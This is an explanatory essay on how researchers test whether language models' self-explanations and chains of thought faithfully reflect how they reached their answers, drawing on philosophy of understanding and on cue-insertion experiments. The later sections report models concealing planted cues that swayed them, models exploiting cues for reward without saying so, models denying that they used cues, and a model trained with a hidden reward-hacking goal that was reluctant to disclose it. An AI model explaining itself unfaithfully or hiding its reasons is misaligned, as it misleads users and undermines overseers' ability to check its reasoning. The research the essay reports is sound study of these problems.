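# Measuring how well AI models understand the reasons behind their outputs

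## What it means to ask a model why it gave an answer

When a user asks a large language model why it gave an answer, the model nearly always writes a reply, which researchers call a self-explanation. People who consult models about medical cases, job applicants or disputed facts may use self-explanations to decide whether to rely on the answer, and some AI safety proposals have overseers read the reasoning that models write down. Both uses assume that the explanation matches whatever produced the answer. Researchers have devised many tests of that match, which differ in their inputs, calculations and criteria for success.

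In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One described a man between 40 and 50 whose chest pain did not fit angina and whose resting electrocardiogram, cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar were normal. Suppose a model answers no and explains that the electrocardiogram, cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. The experimenters then raise the man's age, leave every other detail alone, and the model answers yes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, age must have affected its answer. But the explanation didn't mention age, so a doctor reading it could not have known that the model would answer differently for an older man with the same results.

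### An explanation is more text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each cycle it takes in the whole sequence so far, runs a fixed series of computations on it and produces one more token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ is the text after k cycles, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Along the way the model computes a great many intermediate numbers, its activations, but only the token joins the text. Levy and colleagues compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add a single word before each loss. A person in that position would write down partial results, would leave many small calculations off the board, and might use a private shorthand that an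 onlooker would misread.

When the user asks why the patient does not have heart disease, the model runs the same loop again, with the description, the answer and the request for reasons as input. It never switches to a different mode to print out its earlier computation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argued from this that an explanation cannot reflect how the model produced its answer if that information is not available when the model writes the explanation. In that case, he argued, the text only looks like an explanation.

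The conclusion depends on the "if", and that premise now looks too strong. As Levy and colleagues note, a model that processes the same text again recreates its earlier internal states exactly. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, the computation for a new token can also use activations at earlier positions, including those that led to the answer. The original computation can therefore inform the explanation, and whether it does is a question for experiments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that it partly does, with models able to report on a small set of their internal representations but not on most of their processing. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) reject a model's description of its own "creative" writing process as a case of introspection,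 but accept a minimal case in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.

A model's explanation can also plainly fail to match how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computation that the company's model Claude used to add 36 and 59. One path in the network roughly estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1.

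### Reasons before the answer and after it

A model writes an after-the-fact explanation once it has given its answer, so such an explanation of the heart-disease verdict cannot have influenced the verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses this order in two steps, with x for the input, y for the answer and z for the explanation: the model draws y from the probabilities p(y | x), and then draws z from p(z | x, y). In a chain of thought the model writes its reasoning first, so z comes from p(z | x) and the answer from p(y | x, z). This reasoning can influence the answer, because every word of it is part of the input from which the model computes the answer.

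A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers as an example, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program finds each number by multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but someone who saw only those five would not learn the rule from them. A second program might store every number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract ten before using each one. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the stored numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

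Levy and colleagues hold that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation of the computation. Their analogy supports only the weaker claim that it need not be one, and Anthropic found examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, its activations contained the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore distinguish "explanatory" faithfulness, which is how accurate an explanation is as a description, from "causal" faithfulness, which is whether the written explanation contributed to the answer.

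Asking for reasons at the outset can also change a model's answer, so a tester may be examining a slightly different decision from the one the model would have reached otherwise. Sarkar points out that when a user puts the question and the request for an explanation into one prompt, the request becomes part of the input and affects the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite evidence that such requests can change how often models answer correctly.

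### Faithful, plausible, complete

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Most of this research rests on that distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program reasoned. In the heart-disease case, the remarks about cholesterol and blood pressure might completely satisfy a cardiologist, and the more they satisfy her, the less likely she is to ask about age. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that plausibility varies with the reader, since a doctor may spot a flaw that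 a layperson misses, and that developers optimise models to write coherent and helpful text. This optimisation makes explanations more convincing whether or not it makes them more faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people therefore cannot score faithfulness by judging the quality of an explanation. Anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing a model's explanations with ones written by people does not work either, because a model may reach its answer in a way that no person would. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights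 had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the faithfulness tests of the time to three assumptions about how models reason, and they also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read simplifies the model's computation, so it will fail to match the computation on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. They asked for measures of how faithful a method's explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of possible inputs. Philosophers similarly allow that people can have better or worse knowledge of why something is true.

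An explanation can also be judged on completeness, meaning how much of what produced the output it covers. The normal electrocardiogram and cholesterol may really have pushed the model towards "no", in which case the explanation was accurate but omitted age. Some definitions count such an omission as unfaithfulness. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for instance, measures whether an explanation mentions the true causal factors behind a decision, so omitting one lowers the score. A separate term is still useful because a test may catch false reasons but not missing ones, or the reverse. A strictly complete explanation would have to list every number in the computation, so anyone designing a practical test of completeness has to decide which omissions matter.

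### What "why" can ask for

"Why" can also mean several things, and an explanation has to answer a particular question. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that trace a model's output to features of the input, to components inside the model, or to its training data. Someone asking about the patient might want to know which details of the description mattered, which could be his age and the type of chest pain. Someone else might want to know which parts of the network responded to the age, and how their activity combined with the rest to give "no". A third person might ask which training texts led the model to connect age with heart disease.

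Researchers often investigate all three questions by removing something and measuring how the output changes. They delete a detail from the description, disable a component, or retrain the model without a certain document. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so they estimate the effect instead. Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. If changing the patient's age changes the answer, then age mattered, but the test doesn't show how the model used it or what in its training led it to do so.

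Self-explanations can mix these senses. Claude's remark about carrying the 1 reads as a description of its computation, but Anthropic suggests that it comes from training. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, while it had to learn to do sums in its head without such a guide.

A person who asks why may instead want a justification, meaning reasons that support the answer whether or not they helped produce it. Philosophers have long distinguished between justifying and explaining human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which would be a good reason for it, but the government may have acted because certain ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. The same entry notes that Othello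 kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, which explains the killing but doesn't justify it. Similarly, normal test results are a good reason to doubt that a patient has heart disease, even if a model based its answer on the patient's age. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise distinguishes a document that supports what a model wrote from a training document that influenced the model to write it.

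For many purposes, the user needs a justification of the output. In Sarkar's example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what it does and whether it is right, and an account of the neural network would only get in the way. But a sound justification is no evidence that an explanation faithfully describes how the model produced its output, so a test that rewards sensible explanations does not measure faithfulness.

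### No record of the true reasons

Researchers cannot score faithfulness simply by comparing a model's explanation with a list of its true reasons, because no such list exists. Mayne and colleagues write that ground-truth explanations are "not practically observable". Anyone with a copy of a model can record every activation, but the record is an enormous collection of numbers, none of them labelled with a reason such as "because of the patient's age". Someone has to interpret them, and the interpretation can be wrong or partial. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it displayed might be an artefact of the tools, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words.

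Every test substitutes something observable for the model's true reasons, and Sun stresses that each proxy brings its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. Many researchers change the input. If changing a patient's age changes the model's conclusion, they treat age as a true reason and check whether the explanation mentioned it. Mayne and colleagues test whether reading the explanation helps someone predict what the model will conclude about a slightly different patient. Other researchers inspect the model's activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) judge a model's descriptions of itself against the results of existing techniques for analysing its internals, which they treat as the truth. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for computation shared by a model's decision and its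 report on that decision. Finally, researchers can train a model to act for reasons they have chosen. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated judges that developers use in training, and found that the model was reluctant to disclose this goal when asked directly. The experimenters knew an important reason behind the model's behaviour, but they had to create an unusual model to know it.

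## How knowing why comes in degrees

On the simplest philosophical account, a person knows why a house burned down if she knows that it burned down because of faulty wiring. Lawler gives the general form in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*: someone knows why p if and only if, for some q, she knows that p because q. Two people can therefore both know why something happened but know different explanations. Tom may know that Julien has the hiccups because he ate his lunch quickly, while Tina knows that he has them because something stimulated a reflex of his diaphragm.

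People rank one another by how well they know why something is so, even though this account seems to make knowing why all-or-nothing, since a person either knows that p because q or doesn't. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa imagines Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and Bill, one of her first-year students. Both might count as understanding why the sky is blue, though Bill grasps only a tiny fraction of what Susan does. Philosophers have mostly discussed such differences as differences in "understanding why", and they disagree about whether understanding why is the same state as knowing why.

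### The boy and the fire chief

Duncan Pritchard's main example is a house fire, which Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to find their house burned down, the young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him it was faulty wiring. The boy believes him, and since the chief is a reliable source, the boy now seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. By the simple account, he knows why it burned down. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why, because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire. Alison Hills argues in the same way about someone who accepts from an authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer under modern farming. That person may have nothing to say about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions.

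Lawler uses a distinction from the philosopher Bradford Skow to identify what the boy is missing. In one example, Suzy throws a rock because Billy has been ignoring her. Asking why Billy ignored her is a "horizontal" question, about an earlier cause. Asking what being ignored has to do with throwing rocks is a "vertical" question, about how this cause and effect connect. The boy cannot answer the vertical question about wiring and fire. In Lawler's view, knowing why requires only the information that the fire depended on the wiring, while understanding why also requires information about the facts or principles that link the two.

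Lawler thinks this difference in what a person has to know is the right place to draw the line. Pritchard instead holds that understanding why is an intellectual achievement in a strong sense, which requires either significant ability or overcoming a serious obstacle, and that merely being told something is no such achievement. Lawler replies that people can learn at least some explanatory stories by being told them. If the chief had also said that a bad connection gets hot and that the heat can set fire to the surrounding timber, the boy could have learned that from him too.

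Grimm thinks the boy may already understand why the house burned down. He argues that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might simply accept what the chief says and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might see how the fire depended on the wiring, and so realise that, other things being equal, the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts the second as some understanding. The chief understands much more, but the difference is one of degree. Similarly, Grimm thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, although a chemist could name the sulphur compounds responsible. If he had to know the chemistry to understand at all, he sees no reason why he wouldn't also have to know the basic physics beneath it, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

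Grimm also doubts that the first way of knowing is possible. A boy who gives that bare "yes" may be repeating the words without believing what they mean. Lawler reports that Grimm, Christoph Kelp and Paulina Sliwa all argue that nobody can come to believe "p because q" without some idea of how q leads to p. If they are right, a boy with no such idea doesn't know why the house burned down either, and Pritchard's example doesn't separate the two states. Lawler answers that believing one thing caused another involves some general information, such as that the effect did not also produce the cause, but nothing specific to wiring and fires.

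Hills argues in the other direction, with a case of understanding that she thinks falls short of knowledge. Hannon recounts it in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*. You read a detailed history of Napoleon's career, conclude that he was a great general, and can explain why he was and why Wellington was too. Then a history teacher whom you have every reason to trust tells you that Napoleon wasn't a great general, and you ignore him. In fact, the teacher irrationally dislikes Napoleon. Hills says that you still understand why Napoleon was a great general, but that you don't know why, since you have ignored good evidence against your view. Hannon does not share the intuition, and notes that Hills herself concedes that it sounds odd to say "you understand why but you do not know why".

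Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for understanding. Pritchard places the boy below it, and Grimm places him just above it, provided the boy sees that the fire depended on the wiring. Both would rank the chief above the boy. For measuring how well a person knows why something happened, that ranking matters more than the threshold, and the harder problem is to say what puts one person above another.

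### Whether knowledge itself has degrees

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, surveys views on whether understanding and knowledge come in degrees. Jonathan Kvanvig and Hills hold that understanding does, but that knowledge that something is the case does not. Stephen Hetherington holds that such knowledge also comes in degrees, so one neighbour could know better than another that the house burned down. Berit Brogaard and Amber Riaz defend the view that knowing why, in particular, comes in degrees.

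Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, appeals to ordinary speech. He writes that it hardly makes sense to say that I know better than you do that it is raining, but it makes perfect sense to say that you have better knowledge than I do of why the global mean temperature has risen. This evidence is thin, because people do say things like "you know better than I do that the roof leaks". Someone with minimal knowledge of why the temperature has risen knows only that greenhouse gases caused it, while someone with good knowledge also knows many other truths, including how warming depends on the concentration of the gases and what would have happened at other concentrations. One person could know more of these truths than another even if each truth is something a person either knows or doesn't. So a defender of the simple account can accept that knowing why comes in degrees without claiming,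 as Hetherington does, that each item of knowledge does.

Baumberger does not think good knowledge of this kind amounts to understanding. A person might learn all the extra truths and still be unable to apply them to a new situation. If his opponents count such abilities as part of good knowledge, he grants that it is then enough for understanding, but he maintains that a person can understand without it.

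### Factors and how they connect

Khalifa gives the most explicit account of what more there is to know. Many things help explain why the sky is blue, including the short wavelength of blue light, the way molecules in the air scatter it, the uneven mix of colours in sunlight, the absorption of violet high in the atmosphere, and the workings of the human eye. Khalifa uses the term "explanatory nexus" for all the correct explanations of a fact and the relations between them. Other things being equal, someone who grasps more of the nexus understands the fact better.

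The nexus includes only correct explanations. The fact being explained must be at least roughly true, and whatever explains it must make a difference to it. Khalifa mostly takes "makes a difference" to be about what would otherwise have happened. For example, the wavelength of blue light belongs in the nexus because the sky would have been a different colour if that wavelength had been longer. He also requires explanations to meet the standards of their field and reasonable demands about what exists.

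A list of causes can leave out how they relate to each other and how much each one explains. Oxygen is relevant to every fire, but it is rarely the best explanation of one, partly because it is often present where nothing burns. A person who cites oxygen and wiring as equally good explanations has missed this difference. A person who knows that two factors contributed also has an incomplete understanding if they can't say whether one acted through the other, whether the two were independent, or whether they had a common cause. For example, a worn cable and a dead smoke alarm might be unrelated, or both might result from a landlord's neglect.

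A person's grasp is more complete the more explanations and relations she grasps, the more important these are, and the more detail she has about them. Khalifa warns against turning this into a number. His principle works best when two people grasp the same explanations and one of them also grasps something more, which he thinks is how science often advances. He acknowledges that it gives no clear answer when the measures conflict, as when one person has a highly accurate explanation but a weak hold on the evidence for it, and another has firm evidence for a less accurate one. Which matters more sometimes depends on the context. How much a person must grasp before others will say without qualification that she understands also depends on the context. For example, Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal makes his car move, which is enough for driving in Vermont but far too little for working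 in a repair shop.

Khalifa starts with minimal understanding and builds up to ideal understanding, which for him is simply the state that nobody could improve on. Kelp starts with the ideal and derives the lower degrees from it. Khalifa regards this as a difference in method.

### Accuracy and grounds

A homeowner who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why his house burned down, even if his explanation is coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* takes this example from Pritchard, and few philosophers dispute the conclusion. Smaller errors are harder to judge. Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus thought the Earth orbited the sun in a circle, Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and later astronomers abandoned the idea of absolute motion that both had relied on. She thinks each step improved people's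 understanding of the planets, even though the central claim of Copernicus's theory was false.

Elgin's example concerns understanding a whole subject, which may tolerate more error than understanding why one thing happened. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) proposes three scales for this understanding of whole subjects. If a person is sufficiently committed to a theory, her understanding of the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in holding it. How well she must do on these scales to count as understanding the subject depends on the context.

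Baumberger applies the point about justification to understanding why. Someone who has merely been told that greenhouse gases warmed the planet can defend the claim only by naming the expert who told her, while someone who understands why can give reasons for the explanation itself. But philosophers agree less about justification than about the other scales. In Grimm's example, a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick the only accurate one and learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains because of their superior horsemanship. Most philosophers would deny that she knows this, since she could easily have picked a false book. Kvanvig thinks she could still understand why they dominated. If he is right, a test of understanding can ignore where a person's account came from. Otherwise, two people who give identical answers might deserve different marks.

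### What a person can do with an explanation

Philosophers often describe understanding as "grasping" or "seeing" why something is so. Baumberger points out that this is only a metaphor. It can't just mean having the feeling that everything has fallen into place, because people can understand without the feeling and can have the feeling without understanding. He replaces the metaphor with three abilities, adapted from a list of Hills's. Someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, can to some extent:

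- follow and give an explanation that shows how p depends on q
- work out from q that p is true, or probably true
- do the same for cases that are similar but not identical, reasoning from a changed cause to its effect and from a changed effect back to its cause.

In the fire example, the chief can explain how bad wiring sets a house alight. He can also predict that another house with the same fault is likely to burn, and say what would probably have happened with a different fault. The boy may not be able to do any of this. The words "to some extent" allow for degrees, since a person may handle small changes to a case but fail on larger ones.

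The last ability comes close to answering what James Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions, which Grimm adopts as a mark of understanding. The onion chemist knows that another vegetable with the same sulphur compounds would also make her eyes water, and that an onion bred to lack them would not. Grimm can only say that he would be fine if he stopped chopping. He bases his account of degrees on this difference in how many such questions each can answer. A person need not have learned the answers from a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) raises the possibility that people might first grasp how things depend on one another by handling them, and only later form a mental picture, citing Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski among others. An experienced electrician might know exactly what will happen if she loosens a connection but struggle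 to put the reason into words.

What-if questions are the easiest of these measures to score, because an examiner can mark each answer. But the number of possible what-if questions about a fire is unlimited, so any score depends on which ones the examiner chooses.

### Logics of knowing why and understanding why

Logicians have tried to state some of this exactly. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, represents what a person knows by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A person knows a statement φ if φ holds in every world that her information leaves open. Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, add an operator for knowing why. For a person i, it comes roughly to

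Kyᵢφ = ∃t Kᵢ(t : φ) ∧ Kᵢφ

An agent i knows why φ if there is some explanation t such that i knows that t explains φ, and i also knows that φ is true. The order of "there is" and "knows" matters. An investigator who can't tell whether wiring or arson caused a fire may still know that the fire has some explanation, written Kᵢ∃t(t : φ). She doesn't know why the fire happened, because there is no explanation that she knows to be the right one.

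Xu and colleagues borrow the notation t : φ from justification logic, where t is a justification for believing φ, but use t to mean an explanation of φ. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height, but does not explain why the pole is that tall. In their system, a person can also know why one thing is true and why another is, without knowing why both are true together. They compare this to physicists having quantum mechanics for very small things and general relativity for very large ones, but no single theory of everything. They stay neutral about what counts as an explanation, and about whether people always know why they know what they know. Their operator for knowing why has no degrees, so it does not distinguish the boy's knowledge from the fire chief's.

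The logician Yu Wei separates them by adding a second level. Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Explanation*, gives the formula for understanding why as

Uyφ = ∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)) ∧ Kφ

Here the person needs an explanation t₁ of the fact and a further explanation t₂ of why t₁ explains it. For the fire, t₁ is the faulty wiring and t₂ is how faulty wiring sets a house alight, which also answers Lawler's vertical question. The chief has both explanations, while the boy has only t₁.

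Wei distinguishes four grades of understanding. Minimal understanding takes one level of explanation and is the same as knowing why. Everyday understanding takes two levels, and demanding understanding takes more than two. Ideal understanding takes a series of explanations that ends in something self-evident, so nobody could deepen it further. Wei's example of an explanation is that a piece of iron rusts because iron and oxygen undergo a redox reaction in the presence of water. A person who can say only that has minimal understanding. She would reach the second level if she could add that the iron gives up electrons in this reaction and turns into the flaky oxide called rust, and the third if she could say why iron gives up electrons to oxygen.

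Wei then compares people. Alice understands a fact better than Bob if she has a whole stack of explanations for it and he has only the lower part. But one fact can have several stacks. Suppose Alice goes deeper than Bob on how the wiring overheated, while Bob goes deeper than Alice on how the flames spread. By this definition, each understands the fire better than the other. Wei admits that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to the logic measuring only depth. The proposed remedy is to count the more scientific of two equally deep explanations as the stronger.

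Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, takes another route, and gives every explanation a grade, which is a whole number. A person understands φ at level n if she knows φ and has one explanation, of grade n or higher, that is available in every world her information leaves open. Her degree of understanding is the highest level she reaches, or 0 if she has no explanation that counts. The comparison follows directly:

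(i ≻ j)φ if and only if degᵢ(φ) > degⱼ(φ) and Kⱼφ

i understands why φ better than j does if i's degree is higher and j knows that φ is true. Wei's example is the Earth's orbit around the sun. A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit has a low degree, a physics student has a higher one, and a researcher has a higher one still. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the sun, but not why, has degree 0 and ranks below the child. Someone who has never heard that the Earth orbits the sun is not ranked.

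Because degrees are numbers, two people can no longer outrank each other, and if the researcher outranks the student and the student outranks the child, then the researcher outranks the child. Each ranking concerns a single fact, so the child might outrank the researcher on another. If an investigator can say only that lightning, arson or a campfire started a forest fire, her either-or explanation gets a lower grade than any of the three explanations it joins. Joining two explanations of grade 1 in this way gives grade 0, which supports no understanding. Wei also shows that when the number of levels is limited, "i understands better than j" means only that j knows the fact and i reaches some level that j does not.

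The logic does not supply the grades. Wei says that a more demanding standard might require specificity, systematic integration, or robustness to changed circumstances, and leaves the choice to whoever applies the system. So the 2026 logic avoids the difficulty over Alice and Bob only by assuming that somebody has already placed every explanation of the fire on one scale, and the philosophers disagree about how to do that.

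### Three people explain one fire

Suppose that a loose connection behind a kitchen socket burned down a house, and that three people can each explain the fire.

An insurance assessor has read the official report on a fire. She can name five factors: the loose connection, brittle insulation on the cable, missing fire barriers in the walls, a dead smoke alarm and a late call to the fire brigade. She knows that one botched renovation explains the first three and that the other two were independent of it. All of this is correct, but she knows it only from the report and has no idea how a loose connection could start a fire.

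A fire officer who has walked through the ruins names the wiring, the missing barriers and the alarm, and he knows that a bad connection can get hot enough to ignite timber. From long experience, he can say how the fire would have gone if the kitchen door had been shut, the walls had been brick, or a crew had arrived ten minutes sooner, but he wrongly believes the fire began in the ceiling.

An electrician took the burnt socket apart. She knows about the loose connection but nothing about the rest of the building. But she can explain that a loose connection has a higher resistance, that current passing through a resistance releases heat, and that the heat grows with the square of the current. Suppose the officer answers fourteen out of twenty what-if questions about the fire correctly, the electrician nine, and the assessor five, one for each factor on the assessor's list.

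| Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the house burned down because of the wiring | All three equal |
| Number of factors and the connections between them | Assessor, officer, electrician |
| Depth of explanation | Electrician, officer, assessor |
| What-if questions answered | Officer, electrician, assessor |
| Accuracy and grounds together | Electrician first, no clear order between the other two |

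The assessor, the officer and the electrician each come first on at least one measure. The last row has a gap because the assessor's account is accurate but second-hand, while the officer examined the scene but got a detail wrong. Khalifa expected no general solution to this kind of conflict. His measure of completeness doesn't settle the whole order either, since the assessor leads on the number of factors and the electrician on detail. Pritchard and Lawler would say that the assessor knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Grimm would credit her with some understanding, as long as she sees that the house would have survived with sound wiring. If the examiner asked mostly about currents and connections, the order on what-if questions would change and the electrician would beat the officer.

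So there is no neutral way to score how well somebody knows why. An examiner who counts the factors a person mentions measures something different from one who asks her to predict the outcomes of changed cases, so the two can rank the same people in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

### Testing with graded questions

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose a single measure of understanding for people and AI systems, based on what they can do. Their test would have three levels of increasing difficulty. The examinee would have to give relevant information, then arrange information into an explanation, and then say how things would differ under other circumstances. For the fire, an examiner might ask what the investigators found behind the socket, then why the house burned down, and then what would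 have happened if the circuit had carried half the current. The proposal combines several of the philosophers' measures, but whoever writes the questions still has to decide how much each measure should count.

Questions like these test how well an examinee understands a subject, such as fires. A language model might answer them very well and still explain poorly why it gave a particular answer, just as a good doctor may be wrong about what led her to a particular diagnosis. But an evaluator could ask the same three kinds of question about the model's answer: which details it used, why they led to that answer, and what it would have answered if they had been different.

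An examinee can give right answers without grasping anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. Grimm's parrot could pass a one-question exam. Harder questions don't solve the problem by themselves, because on Lawler's view a person can be told how cause and effect connect, and on Baumberger's she can learn what would have happened in other circumstances as one more fact. If a model was trained on a great many textbooks, its training data might already contain most of the what-if questions an examiner would think of, along with their answers.

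Some philosophers would press the objection further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute, set out by Jaegwon Kim, about what a person grasps when she understands why a metal bar has rusted. On one view, she sees how a statement about the rust follows from a general law and statements about the moisture in the air and the make-up of the bar. On the other, she grasps a connection that exists in the world regardless of what anyone says about it. An examinee who was very good at working out which statements follow from which would satisfy the first view, but a written exam can't easily show whether that skill is enough to satisfy the second.

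Barman and colleagues accept a behavioural idea of understanding, so for them an examinee who could do everything that an understanding person does would understand. Hannon's work lends them some support, since he argues that people call someone an understander mainly to pick out those who can give good explanations, and reliable answers are what matter for that purpose. Baumberger separates understanding from a store of facts because memorised facts don't guarantee the ability to apply them to new cases. This suggests that an examiner could improve the test by asking about situations that the examinee cannot have met before. Such questions make it much less likely that an examinee will pass by recall alone, but they don't rule it out, because every exam is finite and an examinee could have memorised the right answers to all of its questions and still fail on the next one.

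## Whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer

An experimenter can settle some what-if questions about a model's answer by changing the question and asking again, as with the heart patient's age. The change can be as small as one word. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the experimenter adds the word "secretly". The model passes the test only if its explanation of the new answer mentions the secrecy. Experimenters usually turn off randomness in the model's output first, or ask each question many times, so that they don't mistake chance variation for an effect of the added word.

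Each trial has one of four results, because the change may or may not alter the answer, and the explanation may or may not mention the change. The earliest tests used only the trials in which the change altered the answer, and measured how often the explanation mentioned the change. That score has a serious flaw, but most of the best-known results in this field use it.

### Planted cues and inserted words

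Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an authority figure or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought never mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues also tested social stereotypes with questions that asked the model to choose between two people, and added weak evidence about each person. Some explanations used this evidence to justify a choice that the model had really made because of the stereotype.

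Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the inserted-word test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a small language model to answer questions and explain its answers, and a second model to find words to insert that would change those answers. In one example, the first model is given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and must decide whether it implies, contradicts or leaves open the description "a tall person in a suit". The model answers that the sentence leaves this open, since not all men are tall. When "blue" is inserted before "suit", the model's answer changes to "contradiction". The sensible reason would be that the man's suit is black, but the model's explanation is that "a man is not a tall person", with no mention of the colour.

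For each test question, Atanasova and colleagues inserted several words in each of four places, and counted a failure if any word changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Across the four ways of training the model that they compared, the highest failure rate was 37 percent on one set of questions, 52 percent on another and 59 percent on a third. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The failure rate depends on how many words the experimenter tries, since trying more would probably turn up more failures.

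### Reasoning models

Chen and colleagues (2025) also planted cues, of six kinds, in multiple-choice questions to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models were probably not omitting it for brevity. In the same study, models that had learned during training to exploit cues for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports still worse cases, in which reasoning models denied seeing any cue while using one.

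Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. He took 498 questions from two standard exams, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a cue and six times with one. All six cues pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested, which happened in 20 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and averaged 69.7 percent.

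DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its mention rate was 75 percent in Young's, almost twice its rate in Chen's. Young suggests three reasons: his cues were more explicit, the model may have been updated between the studies, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A mention rate therefore means little outside the experiment that produced it, though it can be used to compare models tested with the same cues and the same judge.

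The result also depends on where the experimenter looks for the mention. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate answer, and the user may read only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. Such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither text in 11.8 percent, so a person who reads only the answers will miss more than half of the cases. Young takes the gap between the two texts as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it, so the gap alone can't show that models treat cues differently from anything else.

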